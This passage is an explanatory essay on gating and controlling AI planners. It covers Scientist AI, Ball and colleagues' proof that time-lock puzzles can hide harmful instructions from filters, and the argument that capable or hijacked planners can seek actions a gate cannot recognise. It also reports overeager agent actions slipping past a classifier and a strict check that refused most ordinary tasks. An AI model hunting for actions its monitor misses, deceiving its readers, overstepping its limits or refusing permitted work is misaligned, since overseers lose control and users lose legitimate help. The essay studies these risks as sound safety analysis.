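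Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied that explaining the action was the hard part. A chess computer can recommend a pawn move, but its full reason is a search through billions of positions. If an AI proposed a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people might have no way to check that the resulting protein would do what the AI had predicted. If the designers require explanations that people can understand, the program has to model its readers and choose words for their effect on the readers' beliefs. It could choose a false answer that leads to a good result if it scores answers by their results, or a true answer that does harm if it scores them by accuracy alone. Yudkowsky accepted that a planning oracle might be the best design, but thought that building one safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

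Each was right about a different kind of answer. A driver can look at a route and see that it crosses a closed bridge. For the DNA sequence, approval adds little, because the approver has to trust the prediction. Gwern adds that people check a tool less as they come to trust it, and that a summary may leave out the one drawback that matters to them. Even Google Maps has effects that no individual driver approves, because thousands of drivers following its directions can together make traffic worse. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) goes further and classes an oracle that interacts with a lasting world as an agent whose actions are text.

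### An AI without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances* (the range of things a system can do). A gate reduces affordances. The paper proposes a system called *Scientist AI*, which aims to remove goal-directedness. It would generate theories to explain its observations and estimate the probability that a statement is true. One use would be as a gate for an ordinary agent. When the agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the system would block the action if the estimate was too high.

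*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out how training might produce such a system. Software first rewrites most texts as records of who claimed what. "The vaccine is safe" becomes "this author wrote, on this date, that the vaccine is safe", and the predictor estimates separately whether the vaccine is safe. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating what people say and the aims behind it. Training then uses a fixed set of data and never rewards a prediction for what happened after someone used it. The predictor would therefore get no reward for making the world easier to predict, which answers one of Bostrom's worries.

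The safety argument comes down to an inequality:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of possible predictors that fit the training objective equally well. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would need many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C is small because training has no signal that favours them. Both are plausibility arguments, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the estimates of R and C.

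The guarantee also doesn't cover the ways agents have failed so far. It excludes misuse, prompt injection, mistakes caused by too little data, and the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor. The 2025 paper describes how easily someone could build such an agent by repeatedly asking Scientist AI what to do to reach a goal, doing it and feeding back the result. *AI Safety* (2026) is favourable to the design but still calls for independent verification and operational controls around it.

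Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, question the use of Bengio and colleagues' proposed AI as a gate. Bengio and colleagues accept that the gate would have to be as intelligent as the agent it checks. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent if a trustworthy AI of that ability existed at a similar cost. One possible answer is that judging a single proposal takes less work than searching through thousands to find a good one. How far any gate can keep up with a more capable planner also depends on whether this is true.

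### When the planner is more capable than the judge

The argument that planners will outgrow their gates has five premises:

1. To decide whether an action is harmful, the gate has to predict its consequences.
2. A more capable planner can propose actions whose consequences the gate can't predict.
3. Some of those actions are harmful, and to the gate they look like harmless ones.
4. A planner that an attacker has hijacked, or that has a goal of its own, will search for exactly those.
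5. A judge as capable as the planner could recognise them, but then people need a reason to trust the judge.

It follows that as planners improve, a gate must either let more harm through or refuse whatever it can't follow.

Ball and colleagues proved a formal version for filters that have no access to a model's inner workings. They use a *time-lock puzzle*, a message that is quick to seal but takes a long computation to open. A prompt can hide a harmful instruction in such a puzzle. The model runs long enough to open it, but a much faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The paper also proves that even a filter that runs longer than the model may be unable to tell the model's harmful outputs from safe ones.

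These proofs show, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that such models can exist. Nobody has to deploy one, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models are contrived. But they argue that contrived flaws have become real before, citing an attacker who in 2016 took more than $60 million through a weakness in Ethereum contracts that had seemed only theoretical. The proofs are good evidence against any promise that an outside filter will catch everything, but they don't show how often a filter would miss harm from an ordinary model.

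Premise 1 fails where checking is easier than planning. Mathematicians and programmers needed decades to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's Cube from any position, but anyone can check a proposed solution by making the moves. Similarly, in a machine-checked proof, the prover writes out every step in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each follows from the rules. A sound checker will reject a false proof even if the prover is hostile and far more intelligent than the checker.

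However, a proof establishes only the statement someone wrote down. A planner could prove that its program never writes outside one folder, because "outside the folder" has an exact meaning, which "harmless" lacks. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the business exclude clients with certain characteristics. No checker could check the plan for this harm until someone had thought to write a rule against it.

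Narrow permissions avoid premise 1 in another way, because the gate doesn't need to predict anything. A refund tool limited to $1,000 per call and 20 calls a day can lose at most $20,000 a day, however capable the planner is. A more capable planner may come closer to that worst case, but it can't exceed it through the tool. The company can therefore choose limits that keep the worst case tolerable. This works when a numerical limit can cap the harm. No such limit exists for an agent that needs to rewrite a whole program, negotiate a contract or advise a minister, so for those jobs the gate again has to judge the meaning of what the agent proposes.

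So the capability argument is strong against gates that interpret proposals but weak against gates that limit them. It also depends on premise 4. A planner that makes honest mistakes doesn't search for actions the gate will miss, and it should make fewer mistakes as it becomes more capable. Still, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of overeager actions in the company's own tests, and those actions came from agents that were trying to help. A planner that was trying to get past the classifier would presumably succeed more often.

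### Why people give the separation up

Gwern's essay predicts that people will turn tools into agents, for two reasons. One is delay. By a rule called *Amdahl's law*, removing one step from a process can speed it up by at most a factor of

1 / (1 − h)

where h is that step's share of the total time. Suppose a model works for nine minutes and a person then takes one minute to approve the result. Removing the person makes the process 11% faster, which is hardly worth the risk. If a newer model does the work in 54 seconds, the person accounts for more than half the time, and removing the approval more than doubles the speed. The better the model, the more the same minute of human attention costs.

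Waiting for a slow human can be worth it, but only while the human improves the result. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, people at first chose most of the moves and later picked among the computer's suggestions. Gwern writes that from around 2007, the human's mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Gwern's other reason is that acting makes an AI more intelligent. A system that can choose its next experiment learns more from fewer experiments than one given a fixed set of data. An agent can also do whatever a tool does by not acting, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. But many of the actions Gwern lists take place inside the computation, such as choosing which part of an image to process or which examples to train on, and a planner can do all of those behind a gate. Only experiments that involve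 the outside world need an effector, and a gate can let those through one at a time.

Competition adds to the pressure. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that companies competing for profit and countries competing for military advantage favour more autonomous AI, even where everyone would be safer if all held back. They saw global coordination as the only solution, and hoped that countries would agree more easily if non-agentic AI could supply most of the benefits. Gwern expects regulation and the fear of disasters to slow the change but never remove the pressure.

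Factories are a partial counterexample. Fences take up floor space and slow production, yet after half a century of competition most industrial robots still have them. Laws and standards also bind a manufacturer's rivals, so keeping a fence puts it at little disadvantage. Workers still bypass many safeguards despite these shared rules. Fences also limit robots less than a similar barrier would limit many agents, since a fenced robot can do its whole job behind the fence.

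A software check that refuses work gives people a reason to remove it, and a strict version of Kairos left more than half of ordinary tasks undone. Delay alone is not a reason when the check takes two milliseconds. So far, as these drawbacks would suggest, makers of coding agents have kept a gate but moved most of its decisions from people to classifiers, which answer sooner and interrupt less. A maker that loses customers to a rival with fewer refusals can also loosen the classifier, and users would see only that the agent stopped less often.
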